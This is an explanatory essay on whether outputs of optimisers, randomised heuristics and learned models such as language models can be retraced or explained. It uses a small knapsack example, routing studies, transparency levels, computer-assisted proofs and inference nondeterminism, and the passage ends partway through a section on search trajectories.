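# Explainability for learned and stochastic systems: can users trust outputs they cannot retrace?

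## How optimisers and learned models produce an output

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why a system produced the output it did. Most research on it concerns learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, such as image classifiers and chatbots. Optimisers (or solvers), which plan things such as delivery rounds and hospital operating lists, can also be hard to explain. People may have to act on an answer from either kind of program even though nobody, including the person who wrote the code, can follow step by step how the program reached it. Many of these systems are also stochastic, meaning that their path or output depends on random draws, so two runs on the same input can differ. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, class both large neural networks and randomised optimisation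 as "black-box" approaches. Both may have a well-defined structure, but the process that leads to a particular decision is often too complex for a person to understand.

### Choices, constraints and an objective

An optimisation problem starts from a set of choices, the things the program may decide. Constraints are the rules an acceptable answer has to obey, and an answer that obeys them all is feasible. The objective is the number the program tries to make as small or as large as possible. A very small case is a bag that holds 10 kg and four items that might go into it:

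| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 kg | 10 |
| B | 4 kg | 7 |
| C | 6 kg | 12 |
| D | 3 kg | 5 |

The choices are which items to take, the constraint is the weight limit, and the objective is to make the total value as large as possible. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to pack. Six are too heavy. The best of the other ten is B with C, which weighs exactly 10 kg and is worth 19. The next best are A with B and C with D, each worth 17.

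An optimiser's answer is best only for the problem as someone wrote it down. If D is a first-aid kit that must be packed, and that rule is added, B with C is no longer feasible and the best packing is C with D. Such omissions are routine. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who had built optimisation models for real projects, and one said that 99% of the time the model lacked something the customer needed. The customer would object that a plan was impossible, and the developer would reply that nobody had mentioned the missing requirement.

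Four items allow only 16 packings, so anyone can list and compare them without an optimiser. Each extra item doubles that number, and fifty items allow about 10^15 packings. Routing problems become too large to list with even fewer stops. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments based on a company that sends electricians to customers. The choices are which electrician visits each customer and in what order. Each customer's time window for the visit is a constraint, and the objective is to minimise the total distance travelled. The harder cases shown to participants had only 15 customers and 4 electricians.

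To count the possible plans, write the 15 customers in a line. There are 15! = 15 × 14 × … × 1 orders, or about 1.3 × 10^12. Then cut the line into four routes with three dividers. Customers and dividers together fill 18 places, and the dividers can take any 3 of them, which gives C(18,3) = 816 ways to cut. The total is

15! × C(18,3) ≈ 1.07 × 10^15

plans before anyone looks at a time window. (The count includes plans that leave an electrician at home.) A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about twelve days. With 20 customers it would need some 137,000 years, and a parcel company has a good many more than 20 customers.

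### Exact solvers, heuristics and random seeds

An exact solver returns a best feasible answer and a guarantee that no better one exists. It doesn't have to check every candidate because it can rule out many at once. In the packing problem, A and C together weigh 11 kg, so the solver can discard all four packings that contain both without checking any of them.

A solver can prove that a tour is the shortest without checking every alternative, even on a very large problem. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a tour found by a team of four mathematicians and computer scientists. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. The shortest takes 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days, and no reordering of the stops would save one second of the estimated walking time. The proof uses the cutting-plane method,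 which begins by relaxing the problem. At a fork, half a walker may go down each road, as long as the fractions on the roads in and out of every stop add up correctly. Every real tour also satisfies this looser rule, so the length of the shortest fractional plan is a lower limit on the length of any real tour. The solver then adds restrictions that all real tours satisfy but the current fractional plan breaks, which raises the limit. If the limit reaches the length of a tour already found, that tour is the shortest.

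The tour already in hand came from a heuristic, a method that looks for a good answer quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. According to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, the heuristic had reached 15,386,177 seconds in three independent runs by 14 December 2024. It took about two months more to prove that no shorter tour was possible.

Most users cannot wait two months. One developer interviewed by Lawless and colleagues began with a single model that ran for more than 24 hours, then broke the problem into stages and added heuristics. Others agreed a time limit with the client in advance and stopped improving the program once it was fast enough.

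A simple heuristic for filling the bag is to keep adding whichever item offers the most value per kilogram and still fits. A and C tie at 2 per kilogram, so the heuristic chooses between them by coin toss and can give different answers on the same data. If it picks C, it then adds B and reaches 19, the best possible value. If it picks A, C no longer fits, so it adds B and stops at 17.

A metaheuristic is a general recipe for randomised search that can be applied to many different problems. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps a population of candidate answers and repeatedly combines and alters them, with chance deciding many of the details. The computer gets its coin tosses from a random number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the random seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the coin in the packing heuristic falls the same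 way every time the program runs with seed 1, but may fall the other way with seed 2. The seed is an arbitrary number unrelated to the packing problem.

How much the random seed affects the result depends on the program. Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, tested eight heuristics on 100 new routing problems with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. They ran each heuristic 60 times per problem, with a different seed and a two-hour limit for each run. On one problem with 3,407 customers, AILS-II, a heuristic designed for large cases, reached a total distance of 678,643 in its best run and 678,912 on average, so the seed made little difference. Google's general-purpose OR-Tools reached 748,231 at best and 778,465 on average, about 4% longer than its best. OR-Tools was not tuned for problems of this size, and other settings might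 have helped it. One program accepts no seed, so Queiroga and colleagues shuffled the list of customers before each run, which was enough to change the search.

Then they opened the problems to a 30-day public competition, and one team brought the 3,407-customer case down to 678,024. The best of 60 runs of the strongest heuristic had therefore missed a better solution, though the difference was less than a tenth of one percent. Proofs of optimality are scarce even for much smaller problems. In an older, heavily studied set of 100 problems with 100 to 1,000 customers, 61 have a proven optimum. Specialists believe that most of the best-known answers to the other 39 are optimal too, because years of long runs have failed to improve them. That is decent evidence, but it took a research community to assemble it, and a dispatcher usually has one plan from one run. Liu and colleagues point out that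 unless a plan has some obvious fault, it is very hard to know whether a better one exists.

### Learned models

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, its weights, that training has set and no programmer has written by hand. The smallest example has one weight. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a round will take from the number of stops, using the rule: minutes = w × stops. It has records of two past rounds, one with 10 stops that took 50 minutes and one with 20 stops that took 90. Training looks for the w that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

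E(w) = (10w − 50)² + (20w − 90)²

This is another optimisation problem, with w as the choice and the error E as the objective to minimise. The standard method starts at some value of w, calculates the slope of E there, and moves w slightly downhill, then repeats. The slope here is 1000w − 4600. Starting from w = 4 and moving by 0.0005 times the slope each time, w goes to 4.3, 4.45 and 4.525 and approaches 4.6, where the slope is zero. The finished model predicts 4.6 minutes a stop.

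A neural network, the usual form of learned model today, works on the same principle but has far more weights, sometimes billions. Training normally starts with random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, adjusting all the weights after each small batch. With a single weight, the starting value makes no difference, since every sensible path ends at 4.6. In a large network, a vast number of different weight settings fit the examples about equally well, and two training runs with different seeds generally end at different ones. The two models may then disagree about a new case. A reader can also learn almost nothing from a list of a billion weights, whereas anyone can understand "4.6 minutes a stop".

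The objective in routing is also much closer to users' concerns than the objective used to train a model. Liu and colleagues observe that people who know the problem but are not experts in optimisation can often tell which of two solutions is better, at least when the objective is clear. In routing, they can see which of two plans is shorter, even if they may not know whether either is the best possible. Training scores the model's errors over many examples the user has never seen, and a low average error does not show whether the prediction on the screen is right.

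Language models, the learned models behind chatbots, can include a random step each time they choose a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "Your parcel will arrive on" and the model gives Monday a probability of 0.5, Tuesday 0.3 and Friday 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, then picks Monday if the number is below 0.5, Tuesday if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and Friday if it is higher. It adds that word to the text, the model calculates new probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each choice affects the rest of the answer, because the model calculates later probabilities from the text so far. Operators can switch the randomness off by always taking the most likely word, but they often leave it on. Two customers who type the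 same question may then get different days, and neither day is based on the parcel's location unless the model has access to the firm's tracking data.

Products increasingly combine optimisers and learned models. Developers now use language models to turn a description in ordinary language into constraints and an objective for a conventional solver. Language models have also begun to help design the solvers, and Queiroga and colleagues single out algorithm discovery assisted by language models as a promising direction to come out of the 30-day competition.

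### Who meets the outputs

People have different questions about these outputs. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles, which are the model owner (the developer or the organisation behind the model), the operator (the person who runs the system day to day), the affected party (the person who has to live with the result) and the oversight body (the auditor).

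In a delivery firm, the developer wants to know whether the model captures the business correctly, which constraints shape the routes, and how much the routes would change if the travel-time estimates were wrong. A dispatcher is more likely to ask whether a route will fail if traffic rises by 15%, or what to do when a van breaks down. The driver wants to know why this load went to him and not to a colleague. The auditor asks whether the plan discriminates against anyone, and wants proof that the program enforced the fairness rules. In a hospital, the affected person may be a patient whose operation has been postponed and who wants to know what would bring it forward again.

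An answer that helps one of these people can be useless to another. Analysts have long relied on shadow prices, which measure how much the objective would improve if a constraint were slightly looser. The same idea applies to the bag. If the limit were 11 kg, A and C would fit together and be worth 22, so the eleventh kilogram is worth 3. A developer needs that figure to decide whether to buy a bigger bag, but Aydın and colleagues say this kind of measure gives very little information to a nurse who is questioning her shift.

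Their four roles come from an essay that calls for a new research field, and rest on argument and worked cases rather than a survey of drivers or patients. The interviews by Lawless and colleagues cover only the developers' side, but they show that even developers can see only so far into how a solver works. One had experimented with the settings of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and concluded that "it's still like a black box". Another said that the only thing to do was tweak the parameters and see what happened.

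The developer is better placed than the driver, but the difference is mostly one of degree. The developer can read the constraints, change the seed and run the program again. Neither can retrace the output, which would mean following the steps that led to it and seeing why the program took each one. The driver still has to decide whether to follow the route, and the dispatcher whether to overrule it. Trust is the attitude that the system will help them reach their goals when they stand to lose if it fails. It serves them well only if it matches how well the system performs in each situation.

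## What it would mean to retrace an output

People who ask for an explainable system often want something easier than retracing its output, or something different. Suppose the coin toss in the packing heuristic picks A over C, so that the program stops at A with B, worth 17. Someone who receives that answer could do six different things with it:

| Activity | In the packing problem |
|---|---|
| Replay: run the system again and get the same output | Run the heuristic with the same seed, so that the coin falls the same way |
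| Record: keep a log of what the system did | "Coin chose A. Added B. Nothing else fits." |
| Retrace: follow the steps and see why the program took each one | Read the log with the rule and the weights to hand |
| Explain: answer a question about why the output came out this way | "Why not A with C?" "Together they weigh 11 kg." |
| Check: test a claim about the output, however the program found it | Add 5 kg to 4 kg and see that the bag can hold both |
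| Explore: change the output or the inputs and see what happens | Swap A for C and find that the value rises to 19 |

On a problem this small, anyone can do all six in a minute, so it hardly matters which one they mean by "retrace". On a large problem, some are easy and others impossible. The six also expose different faults. Here the weight check passes and the log is accurate, and only the swap shows that the program missed a better packing.

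### Four hard cases

*Non-Deterministic Solvers and Explainable AI through Trajectory Mining* (Fyvie, McCall and Christie, 2021) describes a company representative who has to tell a customer why their site comes last on the delivery schedule. The scheduler uses randomised search, so each run may give a slightly different schedule. If the scheduler is a genetic algorithm and the company fixes its seed, every rerun on the same data returns the same schedule, but the representative still cannot explain why the customer's site is last.

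A log would be of limited help. Drechsler, Plump and Berger's *Explanation in Bio-inspired Computing* proposes a data model that stores every candidate in every round and its relation to earlier ones. A candidate may be an unchanged copy, a random alteration or a combination of two parents. An analyst can then trace a schedule's ancestry and estimate how much of it came through random steps. The log might show that a random alteration in round 212 moved the customer to the end of the route, but it would not show why schedules with that customer last did better than the others, because that depends on the roads and the time windows.

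A fair lottery is the reverse case. A hospital has one free operating slot and ten patients with equal claims, so it draws lots. Nobody can replay the draw, but a losing patient who asks "why not me?" can get a complete answer: there was one slot, all ten had the same chance, and another number came up. The answer gives no further reason why that particular patient won, because the hospital chose a lottery precisely so that there would be none. Aydın and colleagues count statistical answers like this as explanations, alongside causal ones.

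Suppose a bank adds up a billion payments correctly. Each step is a simple addition, and the bank can keep every one on file, but someone reading one line a second would need nearly 32 years to read them all. Nobody can retrace the total, even though no randomness is involved. Yet the question "why is it so high this year?" may have a short answer, such as three very large payments in March.

The last case is an experienced dispatcher who glances at a route, says it won't work, and turns out to be right. She may offer a reason if someone asks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people may decide by one process and explain by another, so her reason could be sincere and still have little to do with the hunch. It also mentions admissions decisions that selectors attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that were often caused by racial or gender discrimination.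 The dispatcher's colleagues can't retrace her judgement, and they can't replay it because she will remember the route. They can check it by driving the route and keep count of how often she is right.

### "It is random, so it cannot be explained"

Many people treat randomness itself as the obstacle. Drechsler and colleagues locate the difficulty of explaining these algorithms in their use of populations and randomness, and it is true that both make a run harder to analyse. The stronger claim, that a random system's output has no explanation at all, needs an argument along these lines:

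1. The output depends on random draws, and other draws might have led to a different output.
2. Nothing about the problem explains why the draws came out as they did.
3. If an output depends on something that has no explanation, the output has no explanation either.
4. So the output has no explanation.

Different random draws would often have led to a different output, and nothing about parcels or roads explains why a random number generator produced 0.37. The mistake is in step 3.

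Consider a program that packs the bag at random, over and over, and keeps a packing only if it fits and is worth more than the best one so far. Each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of producing B with C. The chance that B with C has still not come up after 100 attempts is

(15/16)^100 ≈ 0.0016

so nearly every run ends with the same packing, though each gets there by a different path. Why B with C and not A with B? Because B with C is worth 19 and A with B only 17. This is a contrastive explanation, meaning that it answers why the output was this and not a particular alternative, and it is equally good whatever the draws were. The draws propose the candidates, but the weight limit and the objective select among them.

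Luck still plays a part. If the program stops after ten attempts, the chance that it never tried B with C is about 52%. If it then returns A with B, the true reason it did not return B with C is that it never tried that pair. The program might also have returned C with D, which is worth 17 too, and only the order of the draws decides between those two. Similarly, a dispatcher may have a good reason to give one driver all the customers north of the river, but no reason except chance to give him that round and his colleague the equally long southern one.

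A random system can have outputs that can be explained, while a neural network is very hard to explain even when it performs exactly the same arithmetic every time.

### Lipton's levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency that a learned model might have, and says that humans have none of them. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the weights in a reasonable time, as a person easily can with the rule "4.6 minutes a stop". Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as 4.6 does here. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For the one-weight model, one can prove that training will always end at a single best setting, even on data nobody has collected yet. No such guarantee exists for deep neural networks.

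Even simple types of model can be hard to retrace. Nobody can work through a linear rule with 50,000 inputs by hand, and Lipton warns that even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He also notes that a decision tree can be huge while the path to any one prediction stays short. In a balanced tree with a million end points, reaching one of them takes only about twenty yes-or-no questions, so a person could retrace a single output without understanding the whole model.

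Later papers use Lipton's levels somewhat differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, treats them as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A genetic algorithm might find a decision tree with four questions, which anyone could simulate, although nobody could guarantee in advance what the search would find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's levels, but it takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights would arguably meet that definition, but it clearly fails Lipton's.

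The levels carry over to optimisers fairly well. An exact solver comes with a proof that it will reach a best answer, which corresponds to algorithmic transparency. Its constraints usually have plain meanings ("no driver works more than nine hours"). But its run may take millions of steps, so it isn't simulatable.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the parts that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Study can remove the weaker kind of opacity. Humphreys thinks that most computational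 science is opaque in the stronger sense, because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation.

A complete record of a system's steps would not be enough to understand its output. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which no one could recognise turbulence or temperature.

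Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate each year, a scientist can know them all and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Beisbart then imagines a super-scientist who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not understand how the steps connect, or know what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. He therefore defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

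Whether people can retrace an output depends on the level of the explanation. One climate model predicted that average sea level would rise by 0.44 m between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart describes three ways to explain that figure: through the computer's electronics, through the calculations, or through the modelled ocean and atmosphere. Humans can follow only the last. A scientist can know the starting state and the equations, and have good evidence that the program solves them properly. Even she would struggle to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. She could find out by changing that part of the model and running it again, but this is exploration and requires no retracing.

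Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulation and machine learning has a source other than the limits of the person examining the system.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians had a version of this argument three decades before Humphreys's paper. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map. A computer checked the individual arrangements. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes their account of what a reader faced: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500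 further diagrams, 400 pages on microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a new kind of mathematics. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument as follows. A traditional proof is convincing, formalisable and surveyable. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore rely on empirical evidence, of the kind used in a laboratory, that the computer works properly. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem from experience, and that the concept of proof has to change.

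Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. A proof too hard for one person to follow is still a proof in the old sense, and the same should hold if nobody can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker said that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's. Teller seems right about what a proof is, and Prawitz seems right about how people know they have one. Alfred Kempe's earlier solution was readable, but Gonthier recalls in *Formal Proof* that the Royal Society took ten years after its publication in 1879 to realise it was wrong. Appel remembered an early audience in which people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while those under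 forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

Secco and Pereira also show that Tymoczko used "survey" in several senses, which they separate using a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler. Local surveyability is the ability to verify every step, and global surveyability is the ability to grasp why the steps, taken together, prove the theorem. Mathematicians have global surveyability for the four-colour theorem, since they can explain why the proof works even though they can't retrace it by hand. For the calculations, Appel offered what he called an "easily replicable proof". Readers could inspect the program and its inputs, and anyone still worried could write their own program and compare the results. Writing a separate program is a better check than rerunning the original, which would repeat any bug in it.

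Mathematicians gradually settled on standards for such work. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) lists replicable code, computations confined to clearly stated lemmas, and extra data for sanity checks. Meanwhile, the proofs have grown far too long for people to read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites the 2016 solution of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, whose proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A program verified it, but nobody has read it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026) warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understands well enough to explain. The computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow appeared on 8 September, and according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, nobody had yet understood any part of it from the text itself.

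### Why language models vary with sampling switched off

A language model with sampling switched off (temperature 0) should give the same answer to the same question every time, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation to rounding.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1000, gets 1004 and rounds that to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010, so the total depends on the order of addition. A language model adds a huge number of values for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

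The order changes between runs because of batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. The server would repeat itself exactly if everyone's requests were repeated, but each user controls only their own. The usual explanation was that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

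The lab asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but every later token depends on which one the model produced. The lab then rewrote parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the deterministic version, or 42 after one improvement.

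Engineers have since tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve the batch-independent method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each computation, and achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than the batch-independent method.

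Batching is only one source of variation. Servers also save intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests of this reuse with one request at a time, a fixed seed and no sampling. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was off. With reuse on, a small Qwen model's output from saved results differed from its output from freshly computed results in 37.4% of multi-step tasks. The figure was 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each, as is common on home computers. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

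Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define a system as deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always produce the same tokens and bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token. They tested the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in four configurations. Three of the four matched throughout on one model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test on another. Scores can differ without changing any words in the output. Their own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved by computer that its scheduling and caching cannot alter the scores.

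### What determinism buys

Determinism makes replay possible, and replay is useful mainly to developers and auditors. A developer can reproduce a fault, change one thing and know that any difference comes from the change. An auditor can confirm that a particular program with particular inputs produced the plan on file. Replaying a language model's output takes more than reusing the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed fixes only the sampling draws, and that variation in the arithmetic and the serving system needs separate remedies.

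Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong tokens. For example, a chatbot that replied "Tuesday" to every question about a parcel would be deterministic even when that answer was wrong. The definition also does not cover differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. Drechsler and colleagues observe that language models sometimes change their answer entirely when the user changes a single expression.

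Fixing the seed can remove useful evidence. A dispatcher who always ran OR-Tools with one seed would never find out how much its routes vary from run to run. Similarly, a thousand identical answers about Feynman from one seed are one answer repeated, so they aren't evidence of strong agreement. The dispatcher can see the spread and still be able to replay each run by running the planner with ten different seeds and saving all ten.

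## Why the result of a randomised search is hard to explain

A dispatcher who runs a planner with ten seeds can keep the best of ten plans. For the packing problem, it is possible to work out exactly how much this helps. Suppose a program picks an item at random from those that still fit, adds it to the bag, and repeats until nothing more fits. It always ends with one of five packs: A with B (worth 17), A with D (15), B with C (19), B with D (12) or C with D (17). Each item has a 1 in 4 chance of going in first, and that item limits what the run can still reach:

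| First item | Room left | Possible packs, all equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 kg | AB, AD |
| B | 6 kg | AB, BC, BD |
| C | 4 kg | BC, CD |
| D | 7 kg | AD, BD, CD |

A run can reach the best pack, BC, in two ways. It picks B and then C with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or C and then B with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The total is 5/24, or about 21%. The chance that at least one of ten runs finds BC is

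1 − (19/24)^10 ≈ 0.90

Suppose a single run returns AB instead of BC because it added A first, which left too little capacity for C. That explanation is true and complete, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept AB. That person would rather know that swapping A for C would raise the value to 19, which is a fact about the solution, or that A and C never fit together, so every pack must leave one of them out, which is a fact about the problem. Explanations of the search, the solution and the problem answer different questions, and a method that provides one may not help with the others.

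### How a genetic algorithm works

The random packer learns nothing from one run to the next, whereas a genetic algorithm builds new candidates from the better ones in its population. Programmers often write each candidate as a string of digits, here 1 for an item in the bag and 0 for an item left out, so that BC becomes 0110. They also write a fitness function, which scores every string. For the bag, the score could be the total value, or zero if the pack is too heavy. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

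1. It creates a starting population at random, say AB (1100), AD (1001), BD (0101) and CD (0011).
2. It selects parents. A common method is the tournament, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest. Suppose two tournaments produce AB and CD, both worth 17.
3. It makes a child by crossover. In uniform crossover, a coin toss for each digit decides which parent supplies it. AB and CD differ in every digit, so the child could be any of the 16 possible packings. With probability 1/16 it is 0110, the best one.
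4. It mutates the child by flipping each digit with a small probability.
5. It replaces the old population with the children, often keeping the best candidate so far, and returns to step 2. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, called generations, or when it has found a good enough answer.

Crossover and mutation both matter because a search can easily get stuck. AB is a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it, because removing an item lowers the value and adding one makes the bag too heavy. To turn AB into BC, mutation has to flip the digits for A and C at the same time and leave the other two unchanged. If each digit flips with probability 1/4, the chance is (1/4)² × (3/4)², or about 3.5%.

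Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022), in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic*, ran a genetic algorithm on strings of 100 binary digits, with 100 candidates in each of 100 generations. Such a run scores about 10,000 of the 2^100 (roughly 1.3 × 10^30) possible strings. Crossover and mutation make random choices for each digit, so the run uses well over a million random draws.

### What stands in the way of an explanation

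Each generation descends from the one before it, so early luck can shape everything that follows and may be the only reason the final answer has some of its features. Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions*, discuss a form of this called hitch-hiking, in which a poor feature spreads through the population because it happens to occur in the same candidates as a good one. In a delivery schedule, an awkward detour might survive because it first appeared in an otherwise excellent plan.

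A full log of the run would list a million random draws. Hardly any would matter individually, because most of them affected candidates that the algorithm soon discarded.

Many problems also have several answers of nearly equal quality. AB and CD are both worth 17 and share no items, so we can't explain B's place in the bag by saying that it is needed to reach 17. In the routing tests described earlier, the seed made little difference to the length of AILS-II's plans. But two plans of almost the same length can send different vans to the same street, so a customer who asks why the blue van came may be asking about a choice that barely affected the objective.

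A randomised search also doesn't prove that the plan it finds is the best one. Unless a separate method supplies a bound on how good any plan could be, no one can give "this is the best plan" as a reason for choosing it.

The last obstacle is how the algorithm encodes a plan. A genetic algorithm for the electricians might store each plan as a line of 15 customers and three dividers, as in the earlier count of possible plans. It would then change a plan by swapping positions 4 and 11, say, or by copying positions 6 to 9 from another plan. A dispatcher thinks about districts, breaks and difficult customers, so even a perfectly accurate account of these changes would need translating before it meant anything to her.

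Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, set out what experts would require from evolutionary algorithms on five real problems, including a robot arm that draws with a pen and the analysis of medical scans. The experts wanted explanations on all five problems, of the result on four and of the search on three. On the robot arm, the main interest was the solution, but knowing how much of the search space the algorithm had explored would help build trust in it. Hardly anyone at first saw a use for fitness landscape analysis, which explains the problem by studying how quality varies across all possible answers, but some became more interested once they heard what it involved. Five problems make a small sample, but the preference for explanations of results matters because much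 of the research explains something else.

### Surrogate models

Singh and colleagues try to explain a single solution by finding which variables most affect its quality. They use a surrogate, a learned model that predicts a candidate's fitness without calculating it. Engineers normally use surrogates to save time when each real evaluation is slow. Singh and colleagues train theirs on the candidates that the genetic algorithm visited and their scores. They then take the best solution found, flip one digit at a time, and record how the surrogate's prediction changes. A large change means that the variable is influential.

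This procedure is easy to carry out on the bag with the real fitness function. Removing B from BC lowers the fitness by 7 and removing C lowers it by 12, so C matters more. Adding A or D makes the bag too heavy. These facts about the solution are useful, but the same procedure would be misleading for AB, because testing one variable at a time cannot reveal an improvement that needs two changes at once. Every single flip makes AB worse, so every digit looks correct, although BC is better.

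The researchers tested the method on four benchmark problems with known structure. One of them, Trap5, is designed to mislead a search. It divides the string into groups of five digits. A group of five 1s scores 5, but any other group scores 4 minus its number of 1s:

| Number of 1s in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A search that improves the score step by step removes 1s and settles on five 0s, a local optimum. When Singh and colleagues trained the surrogate on all 100 generations, the chart of influential variables showed the groups fairly clearly, including a stretch near position 85 where the algorithm had settled on 0s. Another benchmark rewards alternating 0s and 1s. There, too, the pattern was clearer than with a surrogate trained only on the first generation, where random noise obscured most of it.

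The Trap5 chart correctly shows that the search got stuck, but the researchers could recognise this only because they already knew the right answer was all 1s. A planner with the same chart for a staff roster would see a group of variables that all favour 0, and would reasonably take it as support for the roster.

The ranking is a post-hoc explanation, meaning a separate method produces it after the fact, and its accuracy depends on the surrogate's. When the objective is quick to calculate, as in these benchmarks, a program could flip each of the 100 digits and score the results directly. Singh and colleagues prefer the surrogate because it also reflects what the algorithm had learned about the problem. That makes the surrogate more informative about the search, but a user who wants to know which parts of a plan matter has more reason to trust the real objective.

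Either version can still expose a badly written objective. Singh and colleagues point out that metaheuristics are good at finding loopholes in problem definitions. If a ranking shows that a schedule's quality depends almost entirely on one van's starting time, a planner has good reason to recheck the objective.

### Search trajectories

Another approach is to study the whole path of the search. In *Towards explainable metaheuristics*, Fyvie, McCall and colleagues (2025) save every candidate in every generation and analyse them with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with many variables. The method treats each candidate as a point, with one coordinate for each variable. The first principal component is the straight line along which the points are most spread out. The second is the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component's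 weights, called loadings, show how strongly each variable contributes to it.

Suppose a search for the best packing starts with random strings, so that each item is in about half of them, and ends with every candidate at BC. The centre of the population moves from (½, ½, ½, ½) to (0, 1, 1, 0). If the analysis includes equal numbers of starting and final candidates, the first component points along that move, with loadings

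A −0.5, B +0.5, C +0.5, D −0.5

up to a reversal of all four signs. The signs show that the search moved towards B and C and away from A and D. The sizes are all equal, although C is worth 12 and D only 5. Loadings measure how the population moved, which is a fact about the search and only indirectly a fact about what makes a pack valuable.

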